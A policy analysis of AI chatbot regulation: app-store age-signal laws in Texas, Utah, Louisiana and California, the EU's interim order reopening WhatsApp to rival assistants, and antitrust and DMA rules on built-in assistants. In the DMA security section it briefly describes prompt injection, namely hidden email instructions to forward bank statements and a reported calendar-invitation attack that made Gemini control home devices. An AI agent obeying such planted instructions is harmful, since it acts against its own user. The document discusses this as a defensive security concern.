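The Texas act permits the developer to use a 15-year-old's age bracket for safety features and age limits, but does not require a chatbot to have any specific ones. If her parent agrees, the developer can give her the same chatbot it gives adults without breaking this law.

Louisiana goes further and will require developers to use the signal to enforce legal age limits and to apply any safety settings they have created. Utah will let developers ask the store to stop minors from downloading their apps. That option could suit a service like Character.AI, which stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

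The parent's decision depends heavily on the age rating, which the developer assigns in Texas. A developer who applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith is not liable if the rating is wrong. Apple added ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+ in 2025 and told developers to take chatbots into account when they fill in its questionnaire. But an honest developer may not know what a model will say in a long conversation. Some undressing apps were also rated as suitable for children.

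The Fifth Circuit cited a brief in which two child-protection groups say that chatbots have encouraged children towards self-harm, often inside apps that stores rate as suitable for young teenagers. The court used this as a reason to let Texas enforce its law. The claim better supports checking the ratings, which the law does not require anyone to do, because a parent asked to approve one of those apps would see the same misleading rating.

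### How a teenager can get around the checks

The age signal describes the account holder, who may not be the person using the device. If a 15-year-old borrows her mother's tablet, the chatbot receives a signal that she is an adult. The same happens if a parent set up a child's phone with an adult's account.

Many teenagers in Texas will not go through the check. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that Apple applies it only to new accounts. A child who opened an account at 13 in early 2026 could reach 18 in 2031 without a check under this law. Utah avoids this by giving stores a year to check existing accounts.

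It is easiest to give a false age in California, where whoever sets up a phone enters the user's age. A parent can enter a child's age accurately, but a teenager who buys a used phone can enter an adult's date of birth. A store that verifies ages will catch some of these lies. It then has to establish who the child's parent is, which is harder because there is no general register of parents to consult. Utah accepts anyone the store "reasonably believe[s]" to be a parent, so a store might accept an older brother.

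A teenager can also open the chatbot's website in a browser. Utah's law covers pre-installed browsers, but a parent who approves Safari approves access to most of the web. California's law partly addresses this by treating a developer that has received an age signal for a user as knowing that user's age on its website too. This protects a child who signs in to the same account in the app and on the website, but not one who creates a new account on the website.

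A developer can add a chatbot to an app that a parent approved years ago. Snapchat did this with My AI in 2023, and Meta has put its assistant into Instagram and WhatsApp. Texas and Louisiana require new parental consent for some significant changes, including changes to how an app works. But both laws define a significant change as a change to the app's terms of service or privacy policy, so a developer could argue that adding a chatbot covered by the existing terms does not count. In 2026, Utah removed new functions from its list of changes that require new consent. Parents there will have to consent again only if the chatbot changes the data the app collects, its age rating or its content description, or introduces purchases or ads to an app that had none.

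### What a chatbot law can do with an age signal

California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. An operator could avoid some of these duties by not asking users their age.

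California's age-signal law, AB 1043, will make it much harder for developers to claim they don't know a user's age. From January 2027, a developer must request the signal when a user downloads and opens its app, and the law will treat the developer as knowing the information in the signal. IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* highlights this change in how a business acquires "actual knowledge" of age under privacy laws. For a companion chatbot, the signal can trigger every duty that SB 243 imposes for users known to be minors.

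A legislature could impose stricter duties on developers who receive the same signal. It could require a chatbot to refuse romantic role play with anyone under 18, limit late-night use or let parents switch off its memory. It could also ban AI companions for minors, as the GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, proposes. Louisiana already lets most developers who must verify ages under another law use the app store's signal to do so.

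The age signal cannot make the chatbot follow these rules. A short app review is unlikely to reveal whether the chatbot discusses suicide methods with minors, so somebody else has to test that. Age brackets are also only a rough guide to vulnerability. A depressed 19-year-old gets the adult version, and a stable 17-year-old may lose a tool she uses for homework. Protections against chatbots encouraging suicide should therefore apply to every user, as the suicide-prevention protocol required by SB 243 does.

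### What Apple and Google have built

Apple and Google have both built the technical part of the system. In Texas, anyone creating a new Apple account must confirm whether they are an adult, and a minor must join a family group in which a parent approves downloads. These requirements took effect on 4 June, according to iClarified's *Texas App Store Age Verification Law Takes Effect for New Apple Accounts* (2026). Apple gives developers four tools, which let an app request the user's age bracket, read the app's current age rating, ask for new consent after a significant change, and receive notice when a parent withdraws consent. Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, reports whether the user is a verified adult or a supervised minor, and whether a parent has approved or refused.

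Neither Apple nor Google seems to have published how many people it has checked, how often it got an age wrong or how many apps use the signal. There also appear to be no independent measurements. Researchers could measure some of this by creating test accounts with false ages and false parents, and by searching apps' code for requests to the two companies' tools, much as Kollnig and colleagues searched for tracking libraries. They would still have to talk to each chatbot to learn whether a minor's signal changes its answers.

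### One check or many

The best argument for checking ages at the store is that a family has to do it only once. If every chatbot, game and social network verified ages itself, each might collect identity documents or face scans that could leak. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites a breach at the chat service Discord that exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. With an age signal, a companion chatbot receives only the user's age range, such as 13 to 15. A single request is also easier for parents to handle than dozens of different control panels.

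Age checks also affect adults, because a store cannot identify minors without asking everyone's age. CCIA's president compares this to showing identification to enter a bookstore. Apple has objected that Texas's law makes people hand over sensitive information even if they only want a weather app. The app's developer would also receive users' age brackets, which it had no reason to know before. California's system under AB 1043 collects less information, since it does not require documents or face scans. EFF nevertheless considers the law unconstitutional and says it will lead services to block young people from lawful speech. In 2026, California legislators dropped a proposed expansion that EFF had opposed.

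A parent who must approve every free game may start approving requests without reading them. Texas's ban on blanket consent makes this more likely, but it also prevents a store from hiding a companion chatbot in a long list of harmless apps.

The companies' positions follow their interests. X welcomed Utah's decision to make app stores responsible for checking ages, while Apple and Google lobbied hard against it, according to Deseret News (2026). Biometric Update's *Louisiana sees age assurance legislation battle between Big Social, Big App Store* describes the same fight between Meta and Google in Louisiana. If the stores checked ages, Meta would avoid the expense and could blame them for mistakes. Google also has a conflict of interest, since it gains users when children leave parental supervision. Google emailed minors instructions for removing parental controls and stopped after public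 criticism, Deseret News reports.

Meta's argument is self-interested, but it has some merit because Apple and Google already manage the accounts and the parental controls. Still, a social network or chatbot company may have better evidence of a user's age than the store does. A girl who tells her companion chatbot about her ninth-grade homework is probably not the adult in whose name the phone is registered. Texas protects a developer that relies in good faith on the store's signal, and a developer that ignored such clues would probably claim this protection. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 977* (2026) makes such a defense harder. If a developer actually knows that its own information is more accurate, it must use that information or the lower of the two ages.

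## WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

In October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. Nothing suggests it did this for safety reasons. But the European Commission used competition law to reverse the ban, and the same law would apply to a platform that banned chatbots because they were dangerous.

### How chatbots worked inside WhatsApp

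Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to answer passengers' questions. A chatbot company could use it in much the same way. The user messaged the chatbot's number, WhatsApp passed the question to the company's computers, and the model's answer came back as an ordinary message.

Meta opened the interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel's (2026) analysis of the Commission's full decision. The assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the chatbots' replies, which it classed as "service messages".

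Meta has more control over these chatbots than Apple has over an app. Every question and answer passes through Meta's interface, so a chatbot that loses access immediately stops working on WhatsApp, even for existing users. An app that Apple removes from its store keeps working for people who have already installed it. WhatsApp users can still go to the chatbot's own app or website, which Meta doesn't control.

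### From the ban to free access

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans general-purpose AI assistants, with immediate effect for newcomers |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation |
| December 2025 | Italy's competition authority orders Meta to suspend the ban in Italy |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for assistants already on WhatsApp |
| February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its objections |
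| 4 March 2026 | Meta announces paid access in Europe |
| April 2026 | The Commission sends further objections, aimed at the fee |
| 13 May 2026 | Meta stops charging in Europe while it negotiates |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access on the old terms |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals |

Italy could act quickly because it was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. The Italian competition authority widened that case to include the ban and then imposed interim measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The Commission opened its own investigation after complaints from a Spanish rival, the French start-up Agentik and the developer of the assistant Poke, GDN Online reported. The Commission later extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

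Meta responded to the February objections by offering access for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* reports that the offer was for 12 months and was meant to give the Commission time to finish its investigation. The fee was between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. For a user who asked ten questions a day and got one message in reply to each, the chatbot company would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month. Splitting each answer into three messages would triple that amount. Few companies could afford these fees for users who pay nothing.

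The June order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of Meta's average daily turnover, which is roughly $27 million based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. It can also fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

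In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the ban. Meta has admitted rival chatbots there since 11 March but charges for their messages. It has admitted them free of charge in Türkiye since 15 October. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) states that Meta allows general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to. Britain and the United States are not among the countries it lists, so the ban still applies there.

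### The Commission's reasoning

EU law allows a company to be dominant, but Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids it to abuse that position. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission relied on Article 102 here even though WhatsApp also falls under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's special law for very large platforms. To impose interim measures, the Commission needs an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, so its findings against Meta are provisional.

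The Commission's first finding was that WhatsApp has apparently made Meta dominant in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. The Commission was concerned that Meta would use its strength in messaging to gain an advantage in the newer market for AI assistants, so it did not need to show that Meta also leads in that market.

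It then had to explain why Meta could not keep rivals out of a system it had built. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company generally has to share its infrastructure only if competitors cannot do without it. ChatGPT can probably do without WhatsApp, since it reaches most of its users through its own app and website.

The Commission avoided this obstacle by relying on a newer judgment, *Android Auto*, from February 2025. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with an app from the energy company Enel. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the app was successful anyway and that access would only have made it more attractive. The court held that this did not excuse Google, because a competitor does not have to prove that access is indispensable if the company developed its platform for others to use.

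Meta had built its business interface for outside companies, and the terms had not limited AI assistants before October 2025. The Commission therefore considered whether the ban departed from normal competition and could drive rivals out. It provisionally concluded that both were true, and described the ban as refusing access to something "previously open to third parties".

Schrepel shows that this reasoning is new. Of the 676 Commission decisions he analysed, only the WhatsApp decision cites *Android Auto*. In earlier cases where dominant companies cut off existing customers, the fact that they had supplied those customers was one factor within the stricter test. In the WhatsApp decision, the earlier supply helped the Commission set that test aside.

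The Commission treated the March fee as equivalent to the ban. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that rivals could not sustain the fee economically. The order therefore set the price at zero, which Schrepel says the Commission had never done in an Article 102 case. The order did not specify what fee, if any, would be lawful.

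The last step was to show that the harm required urgent action. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes a market at an early stage in which small companies can still challenge large ones. If those companies lost access for several years, they might close before a ruling in their favour. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* cites a study that found such investigations last almost four years on average. The case over Google's shopping service took 14 years, including appeals.

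The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes this to a belief that the legal requirements are hard to meet, and says that several national authorities now act faster. Italy and Brazil acted faster over WhatsApp.

### Meta's defence and the appeal

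Meta argued that chatbot companies did not need WhatsApp because they had other routes to users. On the facts, this argument is strong for OpenAI and Microsoft but weaker for a small company like Luzia, which built its audience on WhatsApp. The Commission answered that the law does not require access to be indispensable, which holds only if it read *Android Auto* correctly.

Meta also said that the chatbots strained systems designed for other uses. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this too. Heavy traffic is a poor reason to ban a small assistant while allowing a large airline to send far more messages, though it might justify a limit on messages or a charge that covers the cost. Meta was also willing to carry the same chatbot traffic from March if it was paid. Ribera added that the order required no new engineering,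 since Meta only had to go back to what it had done before.

Meta's third argument was that the Commission was giving competitors a paid service for free. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports Meta's complaint of "regulatory overreach". This argument was weak when Meta introduced the fee, because Meta's price list from March shows that other businesses could still reply to their customers for free, so the fee singled out AI companies.

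The argument has become stronger since 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging all other businesses for service messages. An airline now pays to answer a passenger in Germany on WhatsApp, while OpenAI can answer the same person for free. Charging both the same rate would end this oddity, but a rate that an airline can afford for an occasional question might still be too high for a chatbot that answers dozens a day.

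The Commission also rejected the claim that free access would discourage investment, reasoning that Meta had already decided to build the interface and let others use it. This argument is persuasive for money Meta has already spent, but less so for future interfaces, because a company that expects to lose the right to close a service or charge for it may decide not to open it.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power to issue interim orders. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal or suspended the order.

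The IMS Health case should worry the Commission. In 2001 it imposed interim measures on the data company, and the court suspended them within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?* recalls this case and argues that the main investigation will have to show that rivals cannot do without WhatsApp. In its decision, the Commission held that it does not have to show this, so the judges' view of that question could decide the appeal.

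Meta's best argument may be that it built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, not for AI companies to distribute chatbots. The Commission can reply that the old terms made no such distinction and that Meta let chatbots use the interface for two and a half years.

### Whether safety played any part

Meta does not appear to have used safety as a defence. The arguments in MLex's summary of the decision are about rivals' need for access, technical pressure and the fee, and Meta's public complaint about the June order was about money.

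The ban would also have been an odd safety measure. It excluded every general-purpose assistant, however carefully its developer had tested it, and left Meta AI in place without requiring it to pass any test. From March, a chatbot company in Europe could return to WhatsApp by paying Meta 13 cents a message, which would not make its chatbot any safer.

The case therefore does not establish how the Commission would treat a real safety rule. In *Android Auto*, however, the court accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would compromise the integrity of its platform or the security of its use. Malicious software clearly fits that description, but it is uncertain whether bad advice from a chatbot does.

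An older case, *Hilti v Commission* (1991), is less encouraging for platforms. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The EU court rejected this defence. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The court said it was not a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considered dangerous. Meta would face the same objection if it banned ChatGPT as unsafe without going to a regulator.

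### Analysis: the same safety test for every chatbot

WhatsApp could instead admit any general-purpose chatbot that passed a published safety test, and require Meta AI to pass it too. Testers might pose as a 14-year-old who mentions suicide, or as a man who wants to track his former girlfriend's phone. They would use the same questions and pass mark for every company, and repeat the test when a model changed. No court or authority has ruled on such a policy. The table is an analysis of how the Commission's findings against Meta might apply to it.

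| Commission's finding | Effect of an equal test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta is apparently dominant in messaging | Remains | A test does not change WhatsApp's position in the market |
| Only Meta AI could stay | Falls away | Rivals that pass can stay, and Meta AI must leave if it fails |
| Meta closed something that had been open | Remains in part | The old terms required no test, so some chatbots would lose access they once had |
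| The fee amounted to a ban | Falls away only if access is affordable | An expensive test could exclude small companies just as the fee did |
| Meta had no convincing justification | Weakens | Meta could point to a specific harm and evidence that the test reduces it |
| Rivals could suffer irreparable harm | Weakens | A safe rival keeps its users, unless it has to wait months for a result |

The test would have to treat Meta AI and its rivals equally in practice. If Meta wrote the questions, it could train Meta AI on them before rivals saw them, or choose subjects on which its own model did well. It would also learn about competitors' weaknesses from their results. An outside laboratory could prevent much of this by keeping some questions secret and reporting only a pass or fail to Meta. A test from a public authority would be legally safer still for Meta, because it would answer the objection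 in *Hilti* that a dominant company had appointed itself the regulator.

Someone other than Meta would also have to decide what happens if Meta AI fails, which is a realistic possibility. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed those passages. A company that excluded a small competitor for such behaviour but gave its own assistant a few months to improve would struggle to defend the difference. Competition authorities objected to similar unequal treatment in Apple's tracking prompts.

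One advantage of testing on WhatsApp rather than in an app store is that a tester can message the chatbot from an ordinary account at any time, without waiting for the developer to submit an update. If the chatbot becomes dangerous after a server-side change, Meta can cut it off the same day. Developers might still recognise the testers' numbers, so the laboratory would have to change them regularly.

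More importantly, a ban from WhatsApp may protect people only a little. If Meta is right that chatbot companies have good routes to users elsewhere, people can keep using a dangerous chatbot on its website. A ban protects more people if most users would not follow the chatbot elsewhere, but it then also does more damage to the developer's business. The exclusions that work best for safety therefore need the strongest justification under competition law. They are easiest to defend when the test measures a serious harm, such as encouragement of suicide, and hardest when it measures something like politeness or political balance.

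Meta could not now introduce the test in Europe on its own, because the June order requires it to admit chatbots on the old terms and a new test would be an extra condition. Meta can presumably still enforce the rules that applied to all businesses before the ban. To impose anything stricter, it would need the Commission's agreement, a change in the order or a separate legal duty.

Other platforms have more freedom if they have not yet opened an interface to chatbots. They can include a safety test in their terms from the start, so that no developer can say it has lost access it was promised. They would still have to apply the test fairly, but they would avoid a finding that they had withdrawn access they previously allowed. Meta had several years to set such a condition but admitted chatbots without one.

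Even a fair safety test would leave Meta AI with one advantage over rivals such as ChatGPT. Meta has built it into several parts of WhatsApp, while users have to find a rival's number and start a conversation with it. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* discusses whether this is tying, which means using a popular product to push another one on its users. Italy was already investigating that question when Meta announced the ban.

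## Built-in assistants and the incentive to race

Google, Apple and Microsoft, like Meta, each control a distribution platform and have their own AI assistant. Google builds Gemini into Android and Chrome, Apple builds Siri into the iPhone, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows. If these companies enforced AI safety rules, they would be policing their competitors and, in Apple's case, a supplier.

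### The assistants and the deals behind them

Gemini is in the strongest position. On Android, it can respond to a spoken command, read the screen and operate other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google added Gemini to Chrome for American desktop users in September 2025. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device that came with Gemini, plus a share of advertising revenue.

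Apple buys much of its AI from Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's own models on Gemini. They did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites its earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple released the result, Siri AI, that autumn. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* notes that Apple's announcement did not name Google.

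Apple also gives its users access to ChatGPT. Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the new Siri app opens with Siri but lets people switch quickly to ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026), unreleased code in the iPhone's software would let Anthropic's Claude work inside Siri in the same way, though Apple may never switch it on.

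Google pays Apple far more than Apple pays Google. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. That is some 20 times the reported price of the Gemini deal. Apple also earns commission when people subscribe to a chatbot through the App Store. At the 30% rate, it gets $6 from a $20 monthly subscription.

Microsoft includes Copilot with Windows 11, and many new PCs have a keyboard key for it. Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft held a stake of about 27% after a reorganisation in October 2025. But Windows users can install a rival assistant from the web, so Microsoft has less power to block one than Apple does.

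The companies have published very little about safety in these deals. In a joint statement, Google (2026) and Apple promise to maintain Apple's "industry-leading privacy standards". Apple adds that its servers handle requests without storing users' personal data or letting Apple see it. Neither company has said who tests what Siri tells a suicidal teenager, or whether Google can change the underlying model without Apple's approval. The contract may settle both points, but outsiders cannot check.

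This arrangement would complicate enforcement. If researchers found that Gemini gave dangerous answers, Apple would have to decide whether to act against the Gemini app in its store. Doing so would mean punishing Google, which pays Apple $20 billion a year, for a fault that Apple's own assistant might share.

### The US search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. His September 2025 remedies ruling also covers Gemini, because he saw generative AI as a likely source of competition for Google's search engine and did not want Google to repeat those tactics.

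Under the ruling, Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Gemini or require phone makers to carry it in return for the Play Store. It can still pay to be the default, but Mehta later limited such contracts to one year. Samsung can therefore take Google's money for Gemini and install a rival assistant as well. The rules on contracts do little to stop Google from building Gemini into its own phones and browser, and Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome.

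Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

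In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues more broadly that judges in two cases found that Google broke the law but left it able to do so again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court. For AI assistants, the payments are the main weakness in Mehta's order, because a one-year contract still tends to go to the highest bidder and few AI companies can outbid Google.

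The order allows some security screening, but Google does not control it. Google must share certain search data with qualified competitors, and a competitor qualifies only if it meets data security standards that the government approves on the advice of a technical committee. A Google contract that forbade Samsung to install any assistant that failed Google's own safety test would be hard to reconcile with the ban on exclusive deals, however good the test was.

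### xAI's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. Apple and OpenAI replied that their arrangement was never exclusive, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. On 14 September 2026 the two plaintiffs announced that they had resolved their dispute with Apple, as Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports. They kept their claims against OpenAI. The court then refused to let OpenAI see the settlement, which it considered irrelevant to those claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

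The case settled without a ruling on whether Apple may give one chatbot a place in Siri and refuse it to others. The settlement also makes Apple harder to judge as a safety enforcer, because Apple threatened to remove Grok while Grok's developer was suing it. Nothing suggests that the two companies bargained over Grok's treatment in the App Store, but the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

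### Europe's order to open Android

The EU has gone further than the American courts by ordering Google to share the functions that make Gemini useful. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to give other companies the same access to Android's features that its own services have. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how this requirement applies to 11 features that AI assistants need. Google must provide the access for free.

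A user will be able to wake ChatGPT by voice while the phone's screen is off, or have it operate a supermarket's app in the background to order groceries. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The decision matters commercially because 60% of EU users have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

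Google has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, September 2026). Google argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and that the order creates security risks. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

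That July, the EU's highest court upheld a €4.1 billion fine against Google in an older case over Android (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). Google had required phone makers to install its search engine and browser if they wanted the Play Store. A similar condition for Gemini would now be very risky in both Europe and the United States.

The same article of the DMA applies to the iPhone, but the Commission's detailed March 2025 order for iOS mainly concerned connected devices such as headphones and watches. Apple (2026) announced in June that it would delay Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the DMA. The delay means Apple does not have to share Siri AI's new functions with rivals, but its European customers have to wait for them.

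The Commission could also regulate an assistant directly. The DMA covers virtual assistants, but the Commission has never designated one, as Constantin notes. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, from the Brussels research centre CERRE, argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could plausibly fit the category. In its April 2026 review of the law, the Commission found no need to amend it for AI.

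### Security as a defence in Europe

The DMA lets platforms restrict access for security reasons, but the exceptions are narrow. Article 6(7), which governs access to a phone's features, allows "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system. Article 6(4) has a similar exception for outside apps and app stores and also allows some measures that help users protect their own security.

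Integrity roughly means that the phone's software keeps working as it should. A chatbot that encourages an eating disorder may do more harm than a malicious assistant that tampers with system files, but only the tampering threatens integrity.

In its 2025 decision on iOS, the Commission interpreted the exception in Article 6(7) strictly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds and rejected them. The Commission also refused to let Apple decide case by case which companies it trusted.

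The Android decision is more generous to Google, which may limit five of the 11 features to assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. These include operating other apps and reading the data they store on the phone, which are also the most useful to an attacker. Suppose an assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements. An assistant that can only summarise the email might produce a strange summary, but one that can operate the email app might send the statements.

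Google must publish final terms for this certification by 1 May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks. Independent organisations will also certify assistants. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial conditions. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

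This is close to the safety test WhatsApp could have set for chatbots, and here a competition regulator has approved the idea. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission can supervise it well. One condition requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is not a measurable standard. Google also approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals.

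Another weakness is that certification applies to other companies' assistants, and the Commission's explanation does not require Gemini to pass. Gemini needs testing too, since in 2025 security researchers used instructions hidden in a calendar invitation to make it open an apartment's shutters and switch on its boiler. Google could dispel much of the suspicion about its motives by giving Gemini the same test and publishing the result.

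Google warns that giving outside apps such deep access could cause a security catastrophe, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argued in April, in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, that the access rules conflict with the EU's own laws on security and data protection. The Commission has since added certification, which answers part of that objection. Whether it answers the rest depends on how demanding the certification test turns out to be.

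### Security as a defence in the United States

The leading American case is *Epic v. Apple*. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued in 2020 after Apple removed the game for taking payments outside Apple's system. Epic wanted the right to run its own store on the iPhone. A trial court in 2021 and an appeals court in 2023 found that Apple's restrictions harmed competition somewhat, but accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for them.

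The courts accepted these reasons because they concern competition between phones. Some people buy an iPhone because Apple checks every app, and a more open iPhone would leave them with less choice of phones. Epic then had to prove that a less restrictive system would protect users about as well without costing much more, and it failed to do so.

That reasoning applies well to a rule that protects a store's own customers, such as a test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. It applies less well to undressing apps, because the victim is often not the customer, though Apple could argue that parents prefer a phone whose store does not offer such apps.

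Under US antitrust law, a defendant cannot justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on price competition among engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings. Google also made security arguments when Epic sued it over the Play Store, and a jury found against Google in 2023.

Apple weakened its credibility later in the Epic case. The judge had ordered it to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple complied by charging a commission of up to 27% on those purchases and showing a full-screen warning. In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, citing an employee's message that the words "external website" would sound "scary, so execs will love it". Any court assessing an Apple safety warning about a rival's AI will probably remember that message.

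### An invented example of acting alone

The law therefore gives platforms some room to set safety rules, but they also need a reason to use it. In an invented example, a store earns 10 a year from AI apps and is considering a safety requirement that would cost it 1 a year and save it 2 in liability and damage to its reputation. If no business moved elsewhere, the store would gain 1.

But a rival store does not have the requirement, so a share *s* of the AI business moves there. The store with the requirement loses 10*s*, so it gains from acting alone only if 10*s* is less than 1, or *s* is under 10%.

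| Share of AI business that moves | Loss from moving | Result for the store |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | −1 |

If both stores adopted the requirement, neither would lose business to the other and both would gain. But each may refuse to go first if it expects to lose more than 10%. An agreement between them would remove that risk, but could expose them to the antitrust claims that browser makers try to avoid by deciding separately. A law that bound both stores would not create this antitrust problem.

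People usually have to switch from an iPhone to an Android phone to leave Apple's store for Google's, and the CMA found that they rarely do. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm, estimated that 14% of American iPhone owners who got a new phone in 2017 switched to Android. If people replace their phones every three years, fewer than 5% of iPhone owners switch each year, for all reasons combined. A safety requirement for AI apps would probably cause only a small part of that switching.

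Those figures are old, but Apple's recent experience supports them. Apple promised a much better Siri in June 2024 and took more than two years to deliver it, while ChatGPT and Gemini improved quickly. Apple still reported record numbers of active devices in January and July 2026. This suggests that few people choose a phone for its built-in assistant, and that even fewer would leave Apple over a safety test that the popular chatbots pass. It doesn't show what would happen if Apple excluded ChatGPT, because owners could install ChatGPT while they waited for the new Siri.

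Both stores therefore seem to be well below 10% if users can leave only by changing phones. But it is easier to subscribe on ChatGPT's website and keep using it on an iPhone, in which case Apple gets no commission. If one chatbot brought in more than a tenth of the store's AI income, its developer could push the store past the 10% threshold by moving all its subscriptions to the web.

New competition rules make it easier for apps to leave Apple's and Google's stores. MLex's *Google, Apple adapt as global authorities reshape compliance in app markets* (2026) reports that regulation has weakened Google's control over Android app distribution and billing. Burrus (2026) notes in *As Competition Enforcers Gather, They Should Open the App Store Gates* that Japan has required Apple and Google to permit other app stores and payment systems since December 2025.

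Burrus represents a coalition of developers that includes Epic and Spotify. He calls monopoly control "a blunt and self-serving instrument for achieving safety" and argues that competition would make stores safer. He may be right about fraud, which customers dislike, but he is less convincing about undressing apps, whose customers want the harmful feature.

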